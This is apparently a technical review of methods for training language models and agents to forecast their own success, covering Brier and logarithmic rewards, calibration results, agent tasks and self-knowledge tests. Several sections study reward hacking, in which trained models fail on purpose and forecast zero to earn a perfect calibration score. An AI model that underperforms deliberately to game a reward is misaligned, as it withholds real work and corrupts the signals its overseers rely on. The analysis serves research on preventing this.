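A model can always get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and forecasting 0. Whether this pays depends on the weight $w$ of the Brier term in the reward $Y-w(q-Y)^2$. For a task with a true chance of success $p$, the honest forecast $q=p$ is best at any weight, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then

$$V(p)=p-w\,p(1-p).$$

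A model that fails on purpose and forecasts 0 earns 0. The slope of the expected reward $V$ is $1-w(1-2p)$, which is lowest at $p=0$, where it equals $1-w$. If $w$ is at most 1, $V$ therefore always rises with the chance of success $p$. If $w$ is larger, $V$ first falls below 0 and returns to 0 only at $p=1-1/w$.

For a task with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 at a weight of 1. At a weight of 3, it earns 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17, so the model would earn more by failing on purpose. The table shows the expected reward of an honest attempt at other success rates and the result for a logarithmic score.

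| Chance of success | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 3 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

At a weight of 3, deliberate failure is the better choice for every task with less than a two-thirds chance of success.

The logarithmic score adds $w\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $w\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalties have no limit. The slope of the expected reward is now

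$$1-w\ln\frac{1-p}{p},$$

and the logarithm grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0. However small the weight, the slope is negative for tasks that are hard enough. A small weight does make those tasks rare. At a weight of 1, failing on purpose pays when the chance of success is below about 65%, but at a weight of 0.1 it pays only below about 1 in 8,000.

This agrees with a theorem by Damani and colleagues. They write the reward as $\lambda Y-S(q,Y)$, where $S is$ any proper scoring rule for which lower is better, and show that a higher chance of success is never a disadvantage if and only if $S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda$ for every $p$. For the Brier score, the left side is $(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$, which is at most 1. Giving the Brier term a weight of $w$ has the same effect as setting $\lambda=1/w$, so the condition is again $w\le 1$.

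RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest safe value. At this weight, the expected reward of an honest attempt is $p^2$, where $p$ is the true chance of success. A model that doubles its chance on a hard task from 10% to 20% gains 0.03 points, compared with 0.1 under an outcome reward. If the model's forecast $q$ differs from $p$, the expected reward is $q(2p-q)$, which is negative whenever the forecast is more than twice the true chance. An overconfident model could then improve its reward by failing on purpose and forecasting failure, although correcting its forecast would improve the reward slightly more.

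When a model forecasts before attempting the task, there is another reason to choose a weight $w$ below 1. Once it has committed to a forecast $q$, success earns $1-w(1-2q)$ more than failure. At a weight of 1 this difference is $2q$, so a model that has forecast 0 gains nothing by solving the task. At a weight of 0.5, success earns at least half a point more than failure, whatever the forecast.

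### Whether models find the loophole

Damani and colleagues built a small game to see if a model would exploit the logarithmic score. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right, and forecast a probability of 0 that its answer was correct. With the Brier reward, the trained model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic reward, it answered −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was 0, and its Brier score and ECE were perfect.

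On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic reward didn't collapse. It answered 59.5% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier reward. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The game's instructions also described the loophole, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model tries. A larger model that explores more might find the loophole without being told.

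Removing the reward for right answers is equivalent to giving the Brier term infinite weight. When the researchers did this to a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions, its accuracy fell to 0. It gave empty or trivial answers with a forecast of 0, so its calibration was again perfect.

### Scoring the forecast separately

The incentive to fail arises because the score for the forecast is also used to train the answer. A developer can prevent this by applying that score only to the tokens of the forecast. Training then doesn't reinforce an answer for being predictably wrong, whichever scoring rule and weight the developer chooses.

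*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model only for the confidence it states in its answer. The model first answers a question, and that answer is treated as fixed. The model then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to give a forecast. The reward is the logarithm of the forecast if the answer was right, and the logarithm of 1 minus the forecast if it was wrong. Because the logarithm of 0 is negative infinity, the method keeps forecasts slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

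After PPO training on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A trained probe had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817). In the same comparison, Leng and colleagues' two remedies, which correct the reward model or its output, left the ECE at 0.326 and 0.361.

Leaving the answer out of the reward doesn't fully protect it from changes during training, since the same weights produce both the answer and the forecast. In the other four models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained, accuracy changed by at most about 1.7 percentage points, falling for Llama-3.1-8B and rising for the other three. ECE fell a lot in these models but stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 for three of them, so Llama-3-8B's near-perfect ECE is not typical.

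The model trained on TriviaQA also forecast better on medical exam questions, where its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA the ECE didn't improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), but the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Damani and colleagues also tried separation, with less encouraging results. They started with their outcome-reward model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the forecast. Accuracy held up at 62.0% and the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that the outcome-reward model was a poor starting point because its outputs had become too uniform, or that learning to answer and learning to forecast help each other.

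The high AUROC in *Rewarding Doubt* suggests that separation alone isn't the cause, though the two experiments differ in model, questions and scoring rule. Neither trains the answer and the forecast at the same time with a separate score for each. That design would keep the forecasts up to date as the model improves, as RLCR does, without rewarding deliberate failure.

The choice of scoring rule may matter less than having one at all. One of Hathidara's experiments trained an agent's forecasts on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks. Six different rewards for the forecast led to AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error, while a reward for the task alone led to 0.56. One of the six was the absolute error, which damages calibration, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration. The attempts were also already over, so the agent couldn't fail on purpose.

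### Forecasts for each sentence of a long text

One forecast says little about a page of text in which some sentences are true and others are not. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train a model to add a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, a fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference material and gives it a factuality score $f$, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. If $c$ is the model's own score on the same scale, the reward for the sentence depends on

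$$f\ln c+(1-f)\ln(1-c),$$

which is highest when $c=f$. The model earns the average over all its sentences. Their main figure for cost is that this is 20 times as fast as methods that write several texts and check whether they agree, because the scores appear while the model writes.

This reward has a version of the same loophole. Zhang and colleagues treat a sentence and its score as a single action, and they deliberately don't penalize false sentences if the model gives them low scores. The logarithmic term therefore rewards an obvious falsehood scored 0 as much as an obvious truth scored 10, and it rewards both more than an informative sentence that might be wrong. To preserve the quality of the text, they add rewards for informative writing. They also test their models on fixed texts, where a model can't improve its scores by writing something easier to judge.

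Zhang and colleagues offer a version based on preference pairs for developers who can't run a fact-checker during training. Both texts in a pair contain the same sentences, but the preferred one has the fact-checker's scores and the other has random wrong scores. This version is cruder because, when the correct score is 8, it treats a 7 as just as wrong as a 0.

### Giving more credit to unlikely right answers

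Some methods try to make a model's token probabilities more informative instead of asking it for a forecast. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) measures a model's confidence in an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. It then compares several answers to the same math problem to see whether the right ones have higher confidence than the wrong ones. As GRPO training went on, accuracy rose, but confidence became less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

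They trace the problem to how GRPO assigns credit. Within a group, all correct answers get the same credit, however likely the model found them, and all wrong answers get the same lower credit. If $t$ is the confidence in a correct answer minus the confidence in a wrong one, GRPO pushes $t$ up equally hard for every such pair, including pairs already in the right order. The proof shows only that this isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking. The evidence that it can make the ranking worse comes from the experiments.

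Their method, CAPO, weights each pair in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{t/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, 0.5 for the larger of their two models. If the right answer is ahead by 0.5, the pair gets a weight of 0.27, and if the wrong answer is ahead by 0.5, it gets 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on right answers that the model found unlikely and wrong answers that it found likely.

CAPO also ignores right answers to which the original model assigns a very low probability, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigns a very high probability, which may contain good reasoning and a small mistake. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early or fell.

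For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the AUROC on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.79 and 0.54, respectively. Wang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy compared with GRPO. When they used the model's confidence to choose among several answers to each of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, the larger model solved 38.3% instead of 33.3%, or three more problems.

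These AUROCs aren't comparable with RLCR's because they only measure how well answers to the same problem are ranked. CAPO helps a user choose the best of several answers. It gives no probability of success and wasn't designed to identify problems on which every answer will be wrong.

### More than the base rate?

RLCR's expected calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA doesn't show that the model learned more than its base rate of success, because always forecasting 62% would score as well.

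The Brier score is more informative. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, the best constant forecast scores $p(1-p)$. The table compares this baseline with the Brier score of the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA, using the accuracies that Damani and colleagues report.

| Test questions | Correct | Brier score, RLCR | Brier score, best constant | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
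| HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The model's AUROC was above 0.5 on every set, so it had learned to do more than repeat a single forecast. Its forecasts on HotpotQA also covered most of the scale, with many between 0.4 and 0.8.

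Part of this skill is detecting missing information. The AUROC was 0.80 on a version of HotpotQA that, like the training data, had paragraphs removed. In one example, the model had to give the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas from paragraphs that listed his French and Italian films but not his nationality. It answered "French", noted that the text didn't state this, and forecast 0.4, while the outcome-reward model simply answered "American".

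However, the model beat the best constant forecast on only one of the six sets it hadn't trained on, TriviaQA. That constant is hard to beat, because choosing it requires knowing the success rate on each set beforehand. The model seems to have based its forecasts partly on its success rate in training. On SimpleQA, which consists of obscure factual questions, its accuracy and ECE suggest that its forecasts averaged about 46%, although it was right only 12% of the time. On CommonsenseQA they probably averaged about 61%, although it was right 91% of the time. Its forecasts were higher on the set where it did better, but the difference was much too small.

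The outcome-reward model had a better ECE than RLCR on CommonsenseQA (0.09 against 0.30) only because it was almost always certain and the questions were easy. Its AUROC was 0.50.

When Damani and colleagues applied RLCR to other models, the resulting confidence scores were less informative about individual HotpotQA questions. OLMo-2-7B ended with an AUROC of 0.58 and a Brier score of 0.24, the same Brier score as the best constant forecast. Qwen3-8B had the same AUROC but a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than the constant forecast. Both models did better on the six other datasets, where OLMo-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.65 and Qwen3-8B had 0.71, although Qwen3-8B had 0.62 with an ordinary outcome reward.

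Rescaling the forecasts could correct most of the miscalibration on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where RLCR's forecasts ranked answers fairly well. The forecasts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, would still be nearly uninformative because their AUROC was only 0.55.

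## Can an agent learn to forecast the outcome of a long task?

Reinforcement learning can teach a small agent to forecast, from its first step, which tasks it will probably fail. There is much less evidence that an agent can learn to tell which attempts at the same task are likely to succeed. Long tasks are harder to forecast than single questions because an agent may take dozens of steps, and each one changes what it sees next.

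### Why confidence in each step is not enough

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error is fatal, its chance of finishing a 20-step task is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If the agent estimates its accuracy per step at 98%, it would expect to finish about 67% of the time. Overestimating its accuracy on each step by three percentage points therefore makes it overestimate its chance of finishing the task by 31 points.

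Real errors are rarely independent. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent that misunderstands a bug reads the wrong files, and then finds the wrong edits plausible. Even if every error is fatal, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time could have any success rate from 0 to 95%. It would succeed 95% of the time if all its errors fell in the same 5% of attempts. If each step's errors fell in a different 5%, it would never succeed, because the 20 steps together would ruin every attempt.

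An agent can also recover from errors, for example by running a test and undoing a bad edit. If it repairs a share $r$ of its errors, and the errors are independent, its chance of finishing 20 steps is

$$\big(1-0.05\,(1-r)\big)^{20}.$$

The chance of success is 60% if the agent repairs half of its errors and 82% if it repairs four fifths of them. To forecast the outcome, the agent needs accurate estimates of both how often it makes errors and how often it repairs them.

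Calibration measures that assess each step separately miss all this. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that a single failed step can ruin an attempt, even if the agent was sure of the others. It therefore reduces the forecasts from an attempt to one number (the last, the average or the lowest) and compares that number with the outcome. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, also criticizes existing methods for treating each step in isolation.

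### One outcome labels every step

Hathidara trains an agent to forecast at every step whether the whole attempt will succeed. The agent reads the task, a log of what it has done, its current observation and a list of permitted actions. It chooses an action and then writes a number from 0 to 100 for the chance of success. If the attempt succeeds after 12 steps, all 12 forecasts get the label 1, and if it fails, they all get 0. Nobody has to decide whether an individual step was right, which would be difficult when many routes lead to the goal.

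For a forecast $c$ and an outcome $Y$, the main version of the reward for a step is

$$r=1-(c-Y)^2+0.1\cdot 4c(1-c)+0.2\,e,$$

where $e$ is 1 if the agent wrote the forecast in the requested format and 0 otherwise. During live training, GRPO runs six attempts at each task and gives each step the credit

$$A=(Y-\bar Y)+(r-\bar r),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the success rate of the six attempts and $\bar r$ is their average step reward. The first bracket is GRPO's usual credit for the outcome, and the second adds credit for the forecast.

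The term $4c(1-c)$ is highest at a forecast of 0.5, to stop the forecasts from collapsing to 0 or 1, but it also makes the reward an improper scoring rule. If the true chance of success is $p$, the best forecast is $(p+0.2)/1.4$, so an agent that is certain to fail does best by forecasting 14%. One advantage is that, with a Brier term of weight 1, an agent still gains about 0.29 by succeeding after a forecast of 14%, whereas it would gain nothing after a forecast of 0.

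### Training on recorded attempts

Hathidara tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three text environments: the household tasks of ALFWorld, the text adventures of TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. The experiments that needed less computation used recordings of the untrained agent. The model received the beginning of a recorded attempt, chose the next action and made a forecast. It got 0.5 points for choosing the recorded action, up to 0.3 for the forecast and 0.2 for the format. It never received the results of its own choices.

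The table shows how well several signals separated the steps of successful attempts from those of failed ones, measured by AUROC.

| Environment | Forecasts before training | Forecasts after training | Step number and output length only | Token probabilities before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.667 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.806 |

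A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better than the trained forecasts on ALFWorld and TextWorld. When Hathidara controlled for both, the trained forecasts still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained ones were close to chance. Training had therefore taught the model more than how far it was into the attempt. The WebShop figure is imprecise because the test contained only about 20 successes.

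Much of this information was already present in the untrained model. The last column measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, with a more even spread counting as a sign of failure. On ALFWorld, this signal predicted outcomes better before training than the model's stated forecasts did after training. Training seems to have taught the model to state part of what its token probabilities already contained.

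Two methods of assigning credit gave very different results in one WebShop comparison. GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs, while a variant that compares each response with the average of the others reached 0.801 and 0.876. With eight responses per prompt, that change only multiplies each response's advantage by 8/7, so the gap probably comes from another difference between the implementations.

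### Training on live attempts

In the live experiments, the agent learned from its own attempts at ALFWorld tasks, which could last up to 30 steps. Hathidara compared four versions of the forecast reward with a control that rewarded only success and the right format. Two versions gave successes and failures equal weight within each group ("balanced"), and two replaced the term that favors 0.5 with one that favors forecasts far from the group's average ("dispersed"). The table shows the results on 128 new tasks. Early steps are the first three.

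| Training | Attempts that succeed | ECE, all steps | AUROC, early steps | Success among the most confident tenth of early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.689 | 49% |
| Success and format only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.708 | 47% |
| Brier | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.761 | 56% |
| Brier, balanced | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.765 | 61% |
| Brier, dispersed | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.790 | 64% |
| Brier, balanced and dispersed | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.737 | 66% |

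Task success stayed near 20%, so learning to forecast better did not clearly reduce the agent's ability. The control barely changed, so the gains came from rewarding the forecasts, not from the extra practice or the format.

Much of the fall in ECE comes from learning the base rate, which is low over all steps because failed attempts tend to be much longer than successful ones and so contribute more steps. In the first three steps, where attempts count about equally, a constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.16. The trained agents did somewhat better, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with 0.229 before training.

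The term that favors a forecast of 0.5 probably explains most of the error that remained in the "Brier" run. Forecasts in that run averaged 16%, while about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. By the formula above, an agent with a 5% chance of success does best by forecasting 18%. Hathidara did not run a live experiment with the Brier reward alone, which might have produced better-calibrated forecasts.

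### Hard tasks, late steps and bad attempts

A forecast can separate successes from failures by reflecting how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how far into the episode the step comes. On ALFWorld, an attempt that is still running after 20 steps has usually gone wrong. A forecast that uses only the step number, and predicts failure for late steps, has an AUROC of 0.817 over all steps, higher than that of any agent, trained or not. In the first three steps, however, its AUROC is about 0.5, which is roughly chance.

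An agent can get a good score by forecasting from task difficulty alone. Suppose it succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard task, and always forecasts 0.8 for the easy task and 0.2 for the hard one. Its AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83, but its forecasts don't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

Hathidara therefore calculated the AUROC in several ways. One version replaces each forecast with the average for its task, which leaves only differences between tasks. Another compares successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task, and a stricter version also requires the forecasts to come from the same step.

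| Comparison | Before training | After training, four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, early steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks, early steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, early steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| All attempts, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |

The gain came from distinguishing between tasks. Before running the experiments, Hathidara had chosen the comparison between attempts at the same task as the main test, and none of the four rewards passed it. On tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, the AUROC fell slightly for all four rewards, though not by enough to rule out chance. The stricter comparison, which also matched the step number, showed no clear change either.

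Training most changed how early the agent could rank the tasks. When the untrained agent always chose its most probable tokens, its first forecast was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks, and its forecasts began to differ only later. The trained agents gave more informative forecasts at the first step, before they had seen the result of any action.

The training helps little if a user can average the early forecasts from several attempts at each task. If the user picked the half of the tasks with the highest average forecast, 36% of the attempts at them would succeed before training, and 35% or 36% after it. The untrained agent's forecasts already contained this ranking, but a single early forecast was too crude to show it.

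### Weak signs of foresight on TextWorld

The TextWorld results are some evidence that an agent can learn to judge its own attempt. After live training, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.265 at the first step (95% confidence interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three steps. All attempts at a task start from the same observation, so at the first step the agent could only have been judging the action it had just chosen. The gain had disappeared by about the fifth step.

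Even after training, the AUROC over the first three steps was only 0.506, practically chance. (The gain of 0.070 covers only tasks that could be compared before and after.) The control, which Hathidara rewarded only for success and format, reached 0.517. Training also made the agent more likely to write a readable forecast in its early steps, and Hathidara could not separate this effect from that of the forecast reward.

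Two other live experiments were inconclusive. On WebShop, the agent succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts before training and 1.6% after it, too few successes to study. A 14-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld had a slightly higher AUROC after training (0.729, up from 0.697), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The live ALFWorld experiments also used only one training run per reward. Hathidara reports around 100 comparisons between trained and untrained agents, so a few would look significant by chance.

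### Search results and error messages

The tools an agent uses can affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave Qwen2.5-3B a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for math problems. They compared its confidence without the tool, with the tool, and after reinforcement learning on how to use it. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in all three settings. The table shows its average confidence in those wrong answers.

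| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | After training with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat a page as evidence because it shares words with the question. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the search agent answered factual questions and the Python agent solved math problems. The Python agent was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers.

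Larger search agents are overconfident too. In *BrowseConf* (2025), when web agents were 90% to 94% confident, even the best was right only 53% of the time. But they were almost never right when their confidence was below 70%, so their confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. *DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to state their confidence in the evidence separately from their confidence in the answer.

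Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents to assess their own answers, using three rewards. Two were the Brier reward of RLCR, with a weight of 1 and of 1/3. The third, MSCR, gives a wrong answer $-\beta_2q^2$ for a forecast of $q$, and a right answer

$$1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big).$$

Whatever the forecast, a right answer then scores at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, the reward is the same as RLCR's with a weight of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, apart from an overall scale. This weight is always below 1, the range that the previous section showed to be safe. If the two constants differ, the forecast that maximizes expected reward is no longer the true probability.

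The results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions show why the weight matters.

| Reward | Correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Brier, weight 1 | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Brier, weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

At a weight of 1, the agent forecast its failures almost perfectly but answered only about half as many questions correctly. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of the reward, which fits the earlier calculation that an overconfident model can gain by failing on purpose. Before training, this model answered 34% of the questions correctly with the search engine and was about 90% confident even when wrong. An attempt with a 34% chance of success and a forecast of 90% has an expected reward of about −0.20, while a deliberate failure with a forecast of 0 earns 0. RLCR's original experiment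 used the same weight with almost no loss of accuracy, so the danger depends on the model and the task.

MSCR improved the AUROC for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the agents got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The improvement in calibration is less impressive. Xuan and colleagues compared it with a rescaling whose strength they fixed in advance, but a rule fitted to known outcomes can improve calibration far more. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used such a rule to cut a model's ECE on trivia questions from 0.618 to 0.029. MSCR's Brier scores were worse than those of the best constant forecast on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where the agents trained, and better only on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions they had not trained on.

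### Choosing what to practise

An agent's forecasts can also guide its own training. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had a small agent choose which tasks to practise by predicting where it was improving fastest. An agent gains nothing from practising tasks that it always solves or that are impossible for it.

The agent was a language model with 248 million parameters, acting in Little-Zoo, a text world where it could pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. To grow a lion, it had to grow a plant from a seed and water, feed the plant to a herbivore, and then feed the herbivore to the lion. About 80% of the 25,000 tasks were impossible because something was missing, such as the water.

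A second copy of the model, with its own trainable weights, learned to predict the chance of success from the task description and the objects present. The outcome of each attempt became a new training example. The system kept old versions of this forecaster and measured progress as the difference between the new and old forecasts. If the forecast for a task rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the progress was 0.3, and the agent practised that task more often than one whose forecast had stayed at 0.

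This method was the only one without expert help that reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible task. On new tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 0.01 for picking up objects and 0.05 for growing plants, but 0.30 for growing carnivores, the rarest and hardest category. A tally of past results for each task had an average error of 0.53 across the categories, because it has no results for a task that the agent has never tried.

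Continual training also keeps the forecaster's labels up to date as the agent improves. But Little-Zoo is deterministic and its tasks fall into a few neat categories, so the agent only needed to recognize the kind of task and whether the necessary objects were there. Gaven and colleagues advise against applying the results to real-world learning.

### Software tasks and larger models

Larger agents can improve their assessments of finished tasks by consulting a record of their past results, without changing their weights. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on LoVeC, tested this in *Confidence Comes from Experience* with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent tasks were software issues from SWE-bench Verified, everyday app tasks and simulated science experiments.

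After each task, the agent writes a short reflection and a forecast. Once the outcome is known, the agent writes a lesson, and the system stores all four together. On a new task, the system finds 50 past attempts at similar tasks with similar forecasts and calculates the share that succeeded. It also shows these attempts to the agent, which names any mistake it keeps making and revises its forecast. The final forecast is the average of that share and the revised forecast. If 60% of the past attempts succeeded and the agent now forecasts 70%, the final forecast is 65%.

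In one of their examples, an agent orders groceries and adds the delivery to a calendar. Every command returns a success message, so the agent is 90% confident that it succeeded, but it never specified a delivery date and the system defaulted to today. The stored lesson is to be more cautious when the only evidence of success is that the commands ran. Accurate feedback from a tool can therefore still mislead an agent.

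On every set of tasks, this method had the best AUROC and the lowest ECE of the methods tested, averaged over the four models. When the agents withheld the 10% of results with the lowest forecasts, the success rate of the rest rose by up to 8.7 percentage points on agent tasks. The ECE is low partly because half of the forecast is an observed success rate. The method requires graded attempts at similar tasks, and it forecasts only after the work is done.

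A separate forecaster can learn from graded runs too. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* trained probes on the internal activations of agents with 7 to 14 billion parameters, taken when the agents chose an action. The probes predicted success with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on short tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so we can't tell whether the probes recognized bad attempts or only hard tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses signals from outside the network, such as changes in the agent's token probabilities over the run.

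*SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge whether a finished coding run would pass its tests, rewarding each correct verdict. The model was right on 78% of one set of 11,872 runs, 65% of which had succeeded. On another set of 5,846 runs, it was right 62% of the time, below the 68% it would have reached by always predicting success. Its verdicts on that set were still somewhat informative, since it approved 67% of the successful runs and 48% of the failed ones.

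Yao and colleagues provide the best evidence that any method can tell good attempts from bad ones at the same software task. They gave a judge several unfinished runs on the same SWE-bench Verified issue. The judge used lessons from other issues to write criteria, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug or recovered from a wrong idea, and scored each run on them. The system then continued only the most promising runs.

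With eight candidates per issue from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a random choice solved 58.6% of the issues and the judge's choice solved 67.6%. A perfect choice would have solved 76.2%, so the judge achieved about half of the possible gain. It did about as well, relative to a perfect choice, on runs by Qwen 3.6 27B. But in separate reinforcement learning experiments, the judge's scores agreed with the final result in only about 60% to 65% of pairs. The scores also only rank runs and don't estimate their probability of success.

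Unlike Hathidara's agent, this judge could compare several attempts side by side. An agent that sees only its own attempt must learn what a good attempt typically looks like at that stage. Hathidara suggests teaching this with training signals that contrast attempts at the same task. Such contrasts may be scarce, since only 15 to 20 of the 128 ALFWorld test tasks had both successes and failures in any one experiment. Collecting them on software tasks would also take a lot of computation, because the agent would have to finish several long runs on each issue before anyone knew which had succeeded.

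## Does the model learn about itself or about which tasks are hard?

A model trained to predict its own success learns mostly which questions are hard for models in general. It can also have a small advantage over another model in predicting whether its own answers will be right, but only on some kinds of questions. The advantage is much clearer when models predict simple features of their own output, such as its second character.

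Suppose a trained model predicts that it has a 20% chance of correctly naming the winner of an obscure scientific prize. The prediction might be based on the model's internal state, in which no name stands out. It might be based on a pattern learned in training, that the model usually gets questions about prizes wrong. Or it might be based on the question's obscurity, since most models get obscure questions wrong. The prediction would be 20% in each case, so checking it against the outcome can't show which of these it was based on.

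### A second model as a control

Researchers usually separate these explanations with a cross-prediction test. They record which questions model A gets right, then train both A and another model, B, on that record to predict A's results on new questions. B can estimate how hard a question is and learn from the record which topics A is bad at, but it has no access to A's internal state. If A still predicts its own results better than B does, it probably has privileged access, meaning information about itself that B couldn't get from the record.

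B can do well without any such access, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose that A and B both succeed on the same 60% of questions and both fail on another 20%, while only A succeeds on 10% and only B succeeds on the remaining 10%. If B predicts that A will succeed on exactly the questions that B answers correctly, it is right 80% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the trained forecasters described above did no better, so a high AUROC is poor evidence of self-knowledge.

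Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test when they introduced P(IK). They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Model A's pretraining went through a high-quality dataset four times, while model B's went through it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

The researchers first trained two models, A and B, each on its own record of answering trivia questions. A's average forecast of its own success was 46.3% on the 650 test questions that only A got right, and 40.8% on the 826 that only B got right. B showed the opposite pattern, averaging 40.9% on the first set and 47.7% on the second. General difficulty can't explain this, because it would push both models' forecasts in the same direction. But each model could have learned which topics it was weak on from its own record, without reading its internal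 state.

The researchers therefore also trained each model on the other's record. The table shows the AUROC of the resulting forecasts.

| Forecaster | Forecasting A's results | Forecasting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Trained from B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B had an advantage in forecasting itself and A had none, which Kadavath and colleagues call mixed but encouraging. One possible reason is that B is a better forecaster in general. If B's general advantage is $g$ and forecasting oneself adds $s$, then

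$$s-g=0.0002\quad\text{and}\quad s+g=0.0257,$$

which makes both $s$ and $g$ about 0.013. A's advantage in forecasting itself would then have been hidden by B's greater skill. This assumes that $s$ is the same for both models, and one pair of models can't show whether it is. Even so, a gain of 0.013 is small next to the 0.36 by which all four forecasters beat chance.

### Simple features of a model's own output

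In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found a much larger advantage when they asked models to predict their own behavior rather than whether they would be right. For example, a model might see the beginning of a sentence and predict the second character of its own continuation. In other tasks, it predicted whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

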